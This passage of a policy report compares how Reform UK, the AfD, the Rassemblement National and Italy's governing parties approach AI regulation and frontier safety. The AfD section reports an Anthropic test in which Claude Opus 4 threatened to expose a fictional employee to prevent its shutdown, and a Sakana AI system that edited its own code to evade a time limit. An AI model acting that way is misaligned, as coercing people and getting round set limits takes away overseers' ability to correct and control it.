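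Burnham's evidence came from the AI Security Institute. As Self reported, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also told MPs that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system that voters of every party depend on.

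Self's report on the day included no reaction from Reform or any other opposition party, but that is weak evidence of what they later thought. The statement makes it harder for them to stay silent. Until then, AI safety was mainly a cause of backbenchers and peers from several parties. Now it is also the project of a Labour prime minister, who has named an international agreement after the city region he used to run. Reform could attack the Compact as another global bargain that restricts Britain, or complain that it leaves the country relying on the goodwill of American companies.

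The government still intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under its rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If Sobel's shutdown powers or similar powers came to a vote, Reform MPs would have to take a position sooner or stay away.

### The other British parties

Labour agrees that frontier AI needs attention but is divided over how far to go. Two months before Burnham's warning, his AI minister complained of too much gloom at Westminster and asked for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). The government has yet to deliver the binding regulation that Labour promised in 2024, partly because of the struggle to agree on its scope that Breese described.

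The Conservatives are more sharply split. In July 2026 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned against regulating so heavily that AI companies would not come to Britain. "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it," she said (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). Yet ControlAI's supporters include two former Conservative ministers, Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI, and John Whittingdale. Another Conservative MP, Desmond Swayne, sponsored the shutdown amendment. Badenoch's remarks were mostly about investment and energy costs and did not reject testing as such, but they are closer to deregulating AI than anything in Reform's published policies.

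The Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors in their 2024 manifesto, and Tucker found that they were the only party that wanted to involve citizens in deciding how society should adopt the technology. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, supports ControlAI's campaign. The Greens proposed tighter rules in 2026, as Sky News reported in *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after 'existential' warnings* (2026). Their 2024 manifesto had already called for a precautionary approach to regulating the harms and risks of AI, in line with European and international efforts, and for protecting privacy, artists' intellectual property and workers' rights.

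Britain has no meaningful polarisation score on AI safety because Reform, which had 22% in YouGov's poll at the end of November, has no known position. If every other party agreed on binding frontier rules and Reform stood five points away on a scale from 0 to 10, Dalton's index would be 4.1, the same as the West European average on cultural issues. If the Conservatives, also on 22%, stood with Reform, it would be 5.0. Reform could thus make AI safety a partisan issue alone, and the Conservatives would add less to the index by following than Reform had already added. Badenoch could equally start the dispute, with Reform joining later.

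### Which path the record supports

| Question | Reform's position | Main evidence | Path it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules | Silent | No policy in the 2024 manifesto or Cavendish's tracker | Neither |
| General AI regulation | Silent | Only a general wish for less regulation | Deregulatory, weakly |
| Platform speech rules | Opposes them | Lasting pledge of full repeal | Deregulatory |
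| Data centres | No siting policy; wants investment in data and AI | Plan for a sovereign wealth fund | Deregulatory, weakly |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Wants more British suppliers | Kruger's conference remarks | Tech-sceptic, weakly |
| Jobs | Wants to automate civil service work; silent on private firms | Kruger's papers and conference remarks | Deregulatory, weakly |

Reform's firmest commitment and its general outlook both favour deregulation. The party opposes the Online Safety Act, promises a bill to repeal various existing laws, and courts entrepreneurs. It presents AI as a source of growth and of savings in government. Reform could easily treat a frontier AI bill as more red tape from Whitehall, especially if Labour proposed it.

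There is less evidence that Reform could turn tech-sceptic, but it is not a consistently free-market party. It would take half of each utility into public ownership and impose a 4% tax on online deliveries by large multinationals to pay for cutting business rates on high-street shops. Kruger distrusts big outsourcing companies and wants British suppliers. If Reform also argued that a sovereign country needs a way to switch off dangerous AI, it would have a platform that fits its nationalism at least as well as deregulation does. Its voters' opinions might push it in that direction too. But there is no sign that Farage, Tice, Jenrick or Yusuf wants to build that platform. The delivery tax is meant to help shops, and Kruger was answering a question about procurement.

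Reform UK appears to have been silent on frontier AI safety, though it leans towards deregulation. If a Labour government put a broad AI bill to a vote now, Reform would more likely oppose it than support it. This forecast deserves only modest confidence because it is based almost entirely on the party's views of regulation and Labour, rather than its view of AI. It is less certain still for a narrow bill on testing models for weapons risks or on emergency shutdown powers, which Reform could present as national defence.

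## Alternative für Deutschland

The AfD has a long and contradictory record on frontier AI, whereas Reform UK has almost none. The AfD's record is long because groups in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, can table motions and submit written questions that the government has to answer. Since 2023 the AfD has used these to ask for bans on some uses of AI, a European rival to the American models and an 80% cut in EU bureaucracy. In July 2025 it also asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on AI that can modify itself.

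### Early support for some regulation

In July 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, AfD members Lenk, Schmidt and colleagues drew up 18 demands for the German government to pursue in the talks (*Umsetzung deutscher Positionen im Rahmen der Trilog-Verhandlungen*, 2023). They wanted a general ban on identifying people remotely in real time for surveillance, for instance by their faces. They also wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private companies, and they called for an international ban on weapons that decide on their own whether to kill. Another demand was that companies be required to disclose which copyrighted works they had used to train generative AI.

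To keep the law from burdening companies, they also wanted simpler checks for start-ups and risk classification cheap enough for companies other than the global technology firms. Member states would have little freedom to add stricter rules, including rules to protect workers. Lenk and colleagues feared that German companies would otherwise disappear. The eight largest German AI firms had together earned about €170 million in 2021, or 0.04% of the worldwide total given in the motion.

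Lenk and colleagues wanted the AI Act to take effect within a year of its adoption, with further changes in the meantime, so their motion was not an attempt to stop it. The final text gave companies about two years to prepare for the high-risk duties. But Lenk and colleagues had little interest in frontier safety. Their motion's only specific demand on generative AI concerned copyright, even though the European Parliament had just proposed special rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

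Christine Anderson, an AfD member of the European Parliament, took a similar line in March 2024 when she explained why the party's delegation had abstained on the Act. Anderson (2024) wrote in *AI* that regulation was "undoubtedly necessary" but that too much of it would make Europe lose more technological and economic ground. She argued that rejecting the Act would have meant giving up on regulation altogether, even for high-risk technologies.

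Most of her fears concerned the state. She feared that police might use biometric surveillance to search the entire population, and that banks might restrict payments by citizens the government disliked. She also warned of a Chinese-style social credit system and of online censorship, which she associated with the pandemic. Her closest concern to loss of control was that autonomous weapons could make human decisions superfluous.

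The AfD opposes much EU legislation on principle, so its abstention suggests that in 2024 the party was undecided about regulating AI rather than hostile to it.

### The 2025 question about loss of control

Elon Musk endorsed the AfD in the February 2025 election. The party's programme called for replacing the EU with a looser league of nations and bringing back nuclear power, and both ideas later reappeared in its AI policy. Replacing the EU would leave the AI Act without the institutions that enforce it, whatever the party thought of the Act's contents.

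That July, the party's parliamentary group put 30 questions to the government about AI systems that act on their own, in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025). The document opens with a test by Anthropic in which the model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. It then describes an experimental system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that edited its own code to get around a time limit.

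Jünger and colleagues took both cases as signs of a new level of autonomy that could escape traditional controls. They overstated the first by citing 84% as the share of scenarios in which Claude behaved this way. It was the share of runs in one version of a single scenario, which Anthropic had designed to leave the model few other options.

Several of their questions concerned measures that go beyond the AI Act. They asked whether the government was considering:

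- a moratorium on developing AI that could modify itself, until comprehensive legal and ethical rules existed
- a separate licence for systems with human-like autonomy or powers of decision
- compulsory isolation of experimental systems, to stop autonomous functions from spreading
- a duty to report for everyone who operates systems that learn or modify themselves.

Loss of control therefore appears in the AfD's record in a strong form. The document contains opinions as well as questions. It calls for more public money for AI that is safe by design, and for Germany to build up its supervisory authorities faster, with enough staff and equipment for audits. It also calls for independent ethics councils and civil society groups to help monitor how autonomous AI affects basic rights.

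This is weak evidence of the AfD's position. Asking whether the government plans a moratorium is not the same as demanding one, and the AfD submits hundreds of parliamentary questions a year. The legal passages also appear rushed. Jünger and colleagues identified the AI Act by the number of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation. They assumed that self-modifying systems would typically count as high-risk or prohibited, and overlooked the chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to their concern.

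In its reply, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), the Bundesregierung referred them to that chapter. It said that the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of these models, that the government planned no national rules, and that it had no further information about the Claude test. It had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects for safe and ethical AI, on top of €50 million a year for five university centres that do some research of this kind.

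Edgar Naujok, one of the nine members who had signed the question by name, praised Donald Trump's loosening of AI rules in November 2025. The two positions were four months apart.

### Independence from America, by American methods

The AfD's first digital motion of 2026 was about political advertising, not AI. In *Politische Chancengleichheit auch im digitalen Raum*, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) called on the government to seek the repeal of the EU's regulation on political advertising and to stop drafting the German law that would apply it. Google and Meta had stopped carrying political adverts in the EU in response to the regulation. Rupp and colleagues complained that this mainly hurt parties that prefer to reach voters online.

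This motion is about platform speech rules, but one of its demands could later affect AI. Under it, the government would have to resist every future Commission proposal that might restrict free expression online, and a rule on AI-generated political content could easily count as one.

In March, Jünger, Höchst and colleagues (2026) proposed a European "AI Airbus" in *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern*. The publicly coordinated project would be led by Germany and modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, the European Space Agency and the physics laboratory CERN. It would develop language models, data infrastructure and computing capacity exclusively under European standards and legal supervision. Under the proposal, Germany would also raise its spending on research and development from 3.1% of GDP in 2023 to 4% by 2028.

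Jünger and colleagues also wanted to stop non-European investors from buying research-intensive companies in AI and other key fields. Public bodies would favour European software and cloud services that complied with EU law and data protection rules. The programme is notably European for a party that wants to replace the EU. It covers who owns and builds AI, but has no separate provision for testing the models that the project would produce.

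The June motion was more radical about regulation. In *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen*, Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2026) called for cutting EU bureaucracy by at least 80%, or else for a new organisation that would guarantee Germany's access to the single market. They did not specify which rules they would keep, so it is unclear whether the AI Act's duties on frontier models would remain. In March they had wanted strict European supervision of AI development, but by June they wanted to abolish most of the regulation that such supervision depends on.

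The same motion shows the party's ambivalence about America. Jünger and colleagues praised Trump's AI Action Plan for setting the United States on a course for innovation and technological leadership. They also warned that Germany was becoming a "digital colony" that paid heavily for foreign products and gave up control of its data. They objected that American companies were the ones benefiting from American policy, and in their view Germany should deregulate as Washington does while buying less from Silicon Valley. They wanted the government to favour mainly German suppliers for the army, the federal police and other security agencies, even if those suppliers were not the cheapest.

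One demand in the June motion resembles a safety rule. Jünger and colleagues wanted ethical conditions for the use of AI without exceptions, with a human always making the final decision. This would limit how an office or a hospital uses AI, but would not require a company to test a model before release. Neither this motion nor the one in March revived the moratorium, the licence or the duty to report.

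### Data centres and power

The AfD's national policy is to build data centres and supply them with cheap electricity. In the June motion, Jünger and colleagues wanted to plan energy and data centres together. They called for the fastest possible return to nuclear power, an end to the coal phase-out and the lifting of sanctions on Russia to increase the supply of energy.

The AfD followed the same reasoning in a written question in September 2026. According to the Bundestag's *AfD thematisiert Nutzung von Abwärme aus Rechenzentren* (2026), the party called data centres essential to Germany's digital infrastructure and noted that they faced increasing energy, climate and environmental regulation. The AfD fights wind farms in the name of the people who live near them, but it makes no similar case against data centres in these documents. It blames high power prices on government energy policy,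 which gives it little reason to blame the technology companies.

### The law applying the AI Act in Germany

The German government was late in introducing the bill that names Germany's AI Act authorities, and the Bundestag first debated it on 20 March 2026. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised clear responsibilities and no new "super-authority" for AI (*Stenografischer Bericht 66. Sitzung*, 2026). He called safety a moat that would protect German industry and denied that it was a brake.

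Replying for the AfD, Jünger called the bill homework dutifully completed for Brussels. He counted 43 new federal posts at more than €13 million a year, and another €33 million a year for the states. He complained that none of this money would pay for research or for a single developer. He ridiculed the planned complaints office as an agony aunt for AI and also objected to the new market surveillance structures.

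Yet in July 2025 Jünger had been the first signatory of the document that asked the government to build up market surveillance faster and staff it properly. He could argue that he did not mean a coordination centre and a complaints office. But a government must employ people to audit high-risk AI, and 43 posts are not obviously too many for the largest country in the EU.

The AfD made a similar reversal in the committee votes of 10 June. The Greens had tabled a motion calling for enough staff and money for the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator that would coordinate enforcement. All seven committees that considered the motion recommended rejecting it, with the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the AfD voting against the Greens and Die Linke abstaining. According to the Bundestag's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026), the AfD objected that the Greens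 were using a misleading label to create more advisory boards from civil society. In its own question a year earlier, the AfD had recommended involving civil society.

On the same day, the AfD helped reject a motion from Die Linke on the social risks of AI. The AfD told the digital committee that the motion would slow competition, innovation and efficiency, according to the Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026).

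The Bundestag adopted the government's law on 11 June. The industry association Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) explained that the law settles which German authorities supervise the AI Act's rules and support companies. The vote is poor evidence of any party's view of frontier safety, because the makers of general-purpose models answer to the AI Office in Brussels and would have had the same duties if the Bundestag had rejected the law.

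### The other parties and the debates of autumn 2026

By September the debate had moved closer to frontier AI. Leading American AI companies had suggested slowing research and development, but the German government was sceptical and did not want this for Europe, according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026). The AfD's question about a moratorium had therefore touched on an idea that the government opposed.

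The government prefers to study the risks. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up an AI security institute on the British model. The institute is to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, especially for cybersecurity. According to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), it had opened under the digital and interior ministries by the start of September.

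On 25 September the Bundestag held a short debate on AI regulation at the Greens' request. Members of several parliamentary groups called for more safety and more independence in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reported that speakers from several groups thanked the Greens for raising the subject. So some goodwill across party lines remained three months after the committee votes.

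The AfD had its own motion before the Bundestag that day, on using AI to protect Germany's borders. *Forderung nach Einführung eines KI-Grenzschutzes* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the motion asked for a "technology-based" system. This is consistent with the 2023 motion, which combined a ban on real-time biometric surveillance with an exemption for border control. The party objects to state surveillance of citizens but not of people who want to enter the country.

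In October the party returned to frontier models. It submitted a written question about the new institute's tasks (Bundestag, *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). In another, it asked what the government knew about Anthropic's model Mythos and its ability to find weaknesses in existing software very quickly (Bundestag, *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026). The AfD is evidently following the subject, but its question about the institute's tasks could lead to either support for the institute or an attack on its budget.

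The Greens have the clearest position in favour of safety rules. Their motion on enforcement, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), praised the AI Act as a pioneering legal framework. In November 2026 they followed it with a motion on limiting the risks of powerful AI systems, which the Bundestag first debated on 13 November (Hausding, 2026, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*). The final vote on this motion will be much better evidence of the AfD's position on frontier safety than anything the Bundestag decided in June, although the AfD could still reject it simply because the Greens wrote it.

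Die Linke also wants strict rules, but mainly against other harms. *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, a motion by Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026), dealt with discrimination, job losses, surveillance at work and AI's electricity use. The party opposed any loosening of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The Christian Democrats, by contrast, thanked the government in committee for its work on the Omnibus's AI provisions, and Wildberger told the Bundestag that the government was pressing for changes to the Act.

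### One party, several positions

| Question | AfD's position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules | Divided | Raised a moratorium and licences in 2025; left both out of its 2026 motions |
| General AI regulation | Mostly opposed, except to limit surveillance, social scoring and autonomous weapons | Motions of 2023 and June 2026; committee votes |
| Platform speech rules | Opposed | Motion of January 2026 |
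| Data centres | In favour, with nuclear and coal power | Motion of June 2026 |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Wants to reduce it | Motions of March and June 2026 |
| Jobs | Almost silent | Opposed extra national protection for workers in 2023 |

All nine AfD members who signed the 2025 question on loss of control also signed the motions of January, March and June 2026. This suggests that the contradictions do not come from rival wings, one close to Trump and the other suspicious of American technology. Either the nine see no conflict between these positions, or they sign whatever their working group drafts. The second explanation seems more likely because the demands are so far apart. If it is correct, the AfD does not yet have a settled view of frontier AI.

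The stronger evidence suggests that the AfD will favour deregulation. It has voted in committee against more staff for enforcement, and its latest general motion on AI would abolish most EU regulation. The evidence for a tech-sceptic turn comes from written questions, which don't commit the party to a position. The party's wish for independence is well documented, but so far it has called for German and European companies to compete with American ones, rather than for limits on what any company may build.

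Still, the AfD would find it easier than Reform UK to turn against AI companies, because it has already published the arguments. After a serious accident with an American model, its leaders could say that they had asked for a moratorium in 2025 and that the government had merely referred them to Brussels. A national licence for foreign models would suit the party better than the AI Act does, because it would come from Berlin and apply mainly to American companies.

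In the June committee votes, the AfD sided with both governing parties against the Greens, so the dispute over how strictly to regulate AI in Germany is currently between the government and the left-wing opposition. With 27% in the polls, the AfD could still polarise the issue considerably. If the other parties agreed among themselves, which they do not, and the AfD stood five points from all of them on a ten-point scale, Dalton's polarisation index would be about 4.4, compared with 4.1 at the AfD's 2025 vote share.

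## Rassemblement National

Marine Le Pen, the Rassemblement National (RN) candidate in the April 2027 presidential election, wants exemptions from the AI Act to encourage innovation in France. She also wants to use public contracts and a national investment fund to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The RN therefore leans towards deregulation for French tech companies and scepticism of foreign ones.

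### The demand for exemptions

Le Pen set out these proposals on 4 December 2026, in a televised AI debate between five candidates. According to Business AM's *L'IA, un enjeu majeur de l'élection présidentielle française de 2027* (2026), she and Bruno Retailleau of the conservative Républicains called for lighter regulation and for exemptions from the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

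Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, an RN deputy who has led much of the party's work on digital policy, had already put all of these ideas to the government in a February 2025 parliamentary question, *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*. He wanted "strategic" French companies to be able to opt out of the two laws, which he called a regulatory prison. Le Pen had proposed the fund in her 2022 campaign, before ChatGPT existed. The RN has thus applied an older economic programme to AI, but has done so consistently, and its presidential candidate has now adopted a deputy's proposals. The RN's position is therefore better evidence than the AfD's question about a moratorium.

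It is unclear which companies would count as strategic and which parts of the AI Act they would be exempt from. An exemption from the whole Act would free Mistral, France's leading AI company, from the duties on models with systemic risk. Mistral probably passed the computing threshold for these duties with Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024. If Le Pen has only data protection and high-risk uses in mind, the exemption would hardly affect frontier safety.

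A French president could not grant the exemption alone, and France has only about 15% of the EU's population, too little to change the law without allies. Le Pen could offer French support on another issue in return for an exemption, or defy the law and face the EU's Court of Justice. Leaving French regulators short of staff would be easier, but they do not supervise the makers of general-purpose models.

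### Whether EU rules hold Mistral back

Lopez-Liguori blamed Europe's weakness mainly on EU competition law, and AI rules were a fairly small part of his explanation. He was speaking in Paris in June 2023 at a colloquium on AI whose proceedings appear in the Fondation Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l’intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025). He wanted to let European technology companies merge until they were monopolies, give the president the power to block the sale of any French company to foreigners, and favour European suppliers in public contracts.

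Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, gave a similar diagnosis to the National Assembly in May 2026. He pointed to a lack of investment, administrative obstacles, energy and Europe's failure to use public contracts as a tool of industrial policy (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI: Mensch’s Realism vs. Brussels’ Rhetoric*). This supports the RN's case for a fund and for national preference more clearly than its case against the AI Act. In July 2025 Mensch joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. But Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that same month, so it evidently found the safety duties acceptable.

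The RN also did not invent the argument that Europe should spare its own AI companies from strict regulation. In November 2023 Emmanuel Macron's government joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A French politician who wants to protect Mistral from EU regulation is therefore not necessarily taking the idea from Le Pen or Trump.

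### French suppliers and American power

The RN's preference for national suppliers has already influenced French law. In a 2023 interview with Souveraine.tech, *La commande publique est un véritable levier pour le développement des entreprises*, Lopez-Liguori described an amendment to the law on the Paris Olympics that favoured French or European suppliers of AI for surveillance cameras. Deputies from Macron's majority co-signed it, and the Assembly adopted it over objections from the left. The amendment dealt with who should build the cameras' software, whereas the AfD wanted to ban real-time biometric surveillance in most circumstances.

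In the same interview he criticised France's domestic intelligence service for using software from the American company Palantir, and the state for entrusting health data to Microsoft. He wanted to exclude TikTok and Huawei from France and to severely punish foreign companies that broke French law. On digital sovereignty he made no distinction between the United States and China, though he acknowledged that America was a democracy and culturally closer.

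National preference does not seem to protect every AI project from criticism. Lionel Tivoli, another RN deputy, asked the government whether it would end its partnerships with an AI company he thought had largely failed, and whether it would build up rivals to the American and Chinese giants.

Lopez-Liguori's parliamentary question appeared in the official record on 12 February 2025, a day after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Lopez-Liguori also wanted less regulation, but he did not side with American business. He opened with Elon Musk's bid for OpenAI, complained that Americans had bought 1,571 French companies since 2014, and accused Macron of begging the Emiratis and Canadians for €109 billion.

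The party is less united on platform speech rules. In 2023 Lopez-Liguori approved of the Digital Services Act, seeing it as part of an effort to protect Europeans and their data from American technology giants and foreign interference. Virginie Joron, an RN member of the European Parliament, has campaigned against the same law as a threat to free speech. American pressure over the law could therefore please one part of the party and offend another.

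Jordan Bardella, the party's president, has shown he will oppose Washington when French or European territory is at stake. On 20 January 2026, after Trump threatened tariffs to obtain Greenland, Bardella called the threat coercion and urged the EU to suspend its trade agreement with the United States. The dispute was not about technology, but his response makes it less likely that the RN would simply adopt an American position on AI.

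### Loss of control, jobs and schools

The 2023 colloquium is the best evidence of how the party's leaders have thought about the dangers of advanced AI. Mathilde Androuët, then an RN member of the European Parliament, said in her introduction that it was undesirable to obey an AI's orders, lose control of processes or delegate decisions to machines. The entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre then described four scenarios, from a halt in progress to a superintelligence millions of times more capable than the human brain. He warned that if France banned AI, its children would end up with Mandarin as their first language.

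Other speakers disagreed about whether there was anything to fear. Norman Lewis, a visiting fellow at the think tank MCC Brussels, called language models sophisticated search engines and dismissed the idea that they could take control of humanity. He thought the AI Act would become a real obstacle, but two other speakers had defended it.

Bardella closed the event by rejecting both naive enthusiasm and what he called "neo-Luddism". He acknowledged "vertiginous" risks, but said that banning AI or drastically limiting it would bring economic and intellectual decline and push any country that did so out of world politics. He was speaking about AI as a whole, more than three years ago, so he could accept a limit on superintelligence without contradicting himself, though it would be harder for him to support a general pause.

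The RN has also taken part in cross-party work on AI. Its deputy Alexandre Sabatou wrote a parliamentary report on recent developments in the technology, *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), with the conservative senator Chaize and the Socialist senator Narassiguin. A report of this kind represents the views of the parliamentary office that commissioned it, so it is weak evidence of party policy.

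The party's leaders make alarming forecasts about jobs but show little wish to slow automation. Lopez-Liguori predicted in 2023 that within twenty years 40% to 50% of workers would have lost their jobs and stopped paying into the pension system. His answer was mainly for schools to teach more art, philosophy and history. He also worried that digital technology was destroying people's ability to concentrate, but he did not propose restricting the AI products that children use. Bardella saw automation as a way to reduce repetitive work and ease labour shortages, for instance in farming, which is a convenient view for a party that opposes immigration.

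Le Pen was more protective of public employees in the December debate. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that she expected AI to raise productivity considerably and thought ministries had too little of it, but did not want to use it as an opportunity to dismiss civil servants. This helps explain why L'Internaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie* (2026) grouped the RN with the left as favouring sovereignty, controls on AI and the preservation of jobs. That grouping fits her position on the civil service but not on EU rules, where her demand for exemptions puts her with Retailleau.

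### Nuclear power and data centres

The RN's energy policy gives it good reason to welcome data centres. Le Pen's 2022 programme promised twenty new nuclear reactors and the removal of wind turbines. France already gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and its net exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. Because the RN expects nuclear electricity to be abundant, it can present data centres as customers for French reactors rather than as competitors with households for power.

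Macron's government makes much the same case. Marc Ferracci, the industry minister, replied to Lopez-Liguori that low-carbon power allowed France to offer competitive electricity prices to companies building AI infrastructure. Le Pen's new reactors would make little difference to data centres built during the next presidential term, because the most recent French reactor, at Flamanville, took seventeen years to build.

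The RN could disagree with the government over who owns the data centres. Lopez-Liguori objected to the foreign money in the €109 billion, which was largely for data centres. An RN government could welcome a site owned by a French company and oppose an identical one owned by an American or Emirati fund. Business AM also reported that environmentalists and residents oppose the building programme because they fear for water, electricity and farmland. The RN has so many rural voters that it would be most tempted to take up the objection about farmland.

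### The rival candidates

BFMTV and CNN held the December debate at an AI business summit in Paris. All five candidates wanted France to have "sovereign" AI (Loupia, 2026, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*), but they disagreed about taxing AI and about EU rules. Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) also described a clash over Europe's role.

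| Candidate | Europe's role | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Le Pen, RN | France first | Sovereign fund from private savings; public contracts for French companies; exemptions from the AI Act and GDPR |
| Bruno Retailleau, Les Républicains | France first | Similar exemptions; 150,000 fewer civil servants |
| Édouard Philippe, Horizons | Practical partnerships between states | Simpler rules that keep essential protections; a somewhat smaller civil service |
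| Gabriel Attal, Renaissance | A single European market | €200 billion of public and private money over ten years |
| Raphaël Glucksmann, Socialists and Place publique | A single European market | A European fund; taxes on the gains from automation to pay for social protection |

Le Pen argued that France should not have to wait for the EU's slow search for consensus. Attal and Glucksmann replied that without a single European market France could become a digital colony. They have a point about companies like Mistral, which would find it hard to compete with American rivals by selling only in France. In 2023 and 2025 Lopez-Liguori had called for favouring French "and European" companies, so Le Pen's position in December was narrower than her party's earlier one.

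Retailleau's AI policy is more detailed than Le Pen's. He devotes 56 pages of his programme to the subject, according to L'Internaute, while she has so far offered only occasional statements or a few specific measures. In *Sur l’IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans*, Retailleau (2026) wrote that he used ChatGPT and Claude every day and would soon use Mistral's assistant. Philippe's party, Horizons, shares some of the RN's concerns. In the AI issue of its review, Horizons (2025) called for "digital rearmament" and for large public orders, some for France and others for Europe.

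The debate left out Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the polls put second, so it gives little indication of how Le Pen would argue over AI against him in a second round. The parties had also debated AI in Marseille in September. Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer* reported that the left wanted more regulation there and the right wanted to let entrepreneurs work. The Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, proposed an international scientific body for AI like the one for climate. Of the ideas the candidates and parties put forward in the two debates, this is the closest to frontier safety.

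### What digital sovereignty implies for safety rules

A wish for digital sovereignty can support several incompatible policies on safety, depending on which company a politician is thinking of.

The RN openly argues that sovereignty justifies lighter rules for a national company that is trying to catch up. But a model's dangers do not depend on its maker's nationality. Mistral publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of its models, so people anywhere can download and run them. If one of those models could help someone make a biological weapon, French ownership would not make anyone safer.

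The same principle supports stricter rules for foreign companies. A state that cannot examine the models its ministries and hospitals use has to trust the companies that made them. France created a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in January 2025, and a nationalist government could require it to test American models before any public body bought them. This would suit the RN, which already wants to use public contracts as a political tool and would not need Brussels to approve every test. But Lopez-Liguori's demands concern ownership, data and obedience to French law, and meeting them would not show whether a model was dangerous.

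Fear of losing access to foreign AI models complicates the case for strict rules on foreign companies. After Washington made Anthropic reserve its most advanced models for Americans, a deputy from Philippe's camp asked the economy minister which sovereign alternatives France could rely on the next time a foreign power cut off its access, according to the Assemblée nationale. Someone with this worry wants French models quickly, but may hesitate to impose conditions that give American companies another reason to stay away.

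A party with one standard for French models and another for foreign ones does not fit on a single scale from weak to strict rules. Suppose, for illustration, that every rival stands at 7 out of 10, while the RN stands at 2 on French models and 8 on foreign ones. With Le Pen's polling average of 33.9% as the RN's share, Dalton's polarisation index would be 4.7 for French models and 0.9 for foreign ones. Averaging the RN's two positions to 5 would give an index of 1.9 and hide the sharp disagreement about French models.

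Such a double standard would also be difficult to maintain. Other member states would want exemptions for their own companies, and Washington would call the arrangement discrimination. In December 2025 the American trade representative named Mistral among the European companies that could suffer if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American ones. If a President Le Pen failed to win special treatment for French companies, she would have to accept the Act or try to weaken it for everyone. Her party's record suggests that she would try to weaken it, although the party's dislike of American companies makes this less certain than it would be for a party that simply wanted less regulation.

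The RN's position therefore depends largely on Mistral. As long as France has a company that might compete with the Americans, the party has a national reason to oppose safety duties on model makers. If Mistral fell far behind or came under American ownership, the RN would have no French champion to protect and would lose very little by accepting strict rules for frontier models.

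## Fratelli d'Italia and the Lega in government

Italy is the main test of what populist-right parties do about AI once they have power, since Marine Le Pen has so far only said what she would do about the AI Act. Giorgia Meloni has been Italy's prime minister since October 2022, and her government took part in the negotiations on the AI Act. Her coalition of Fratelli d'Italia, the Lega and Forza Italia passed a national AI law in September 2025.

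### Law 132

The cabinet approved the bill in April 2024, and it needed three readings in parliament, according to Fotina's *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*. When Law 132 took effect on 10 October 2025, Italy became the first EU country with a framework law on AI, as Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) noted. The AI Act does not require such a law, and Germany's law mainly settles who enforces the Act.

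The text, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), opens with general principles such as transparency, human oversight and respect for people's power to make their own decisions. Many of the other articles deal with particular fields:

| Field | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Minors | Children under 14 need parental consent to use AI. Older teenagers can consent to the use of their data if the information they get is clear |
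| Health | Doctors make the decisions. Patients have a right to know about the use of AI, which must not ration care by discriminatory criteria |
| Work | Employers must inform workers about AI in cases that an earlier law defines. An observatory at the labour ministry monitors the effect on jobs |
| Professions | Lawyers, accountants and others may use AI only to support their own work, and must tell their clients |
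| Justice | Only judges may interpret the law, weigh the evidence and reach decisions |
| Public purchasing | Public bodies may favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres |

The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) oversees the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) carries out inspections and imposes penalties. Financial regulators remain responsible for banks, markets and insurers.

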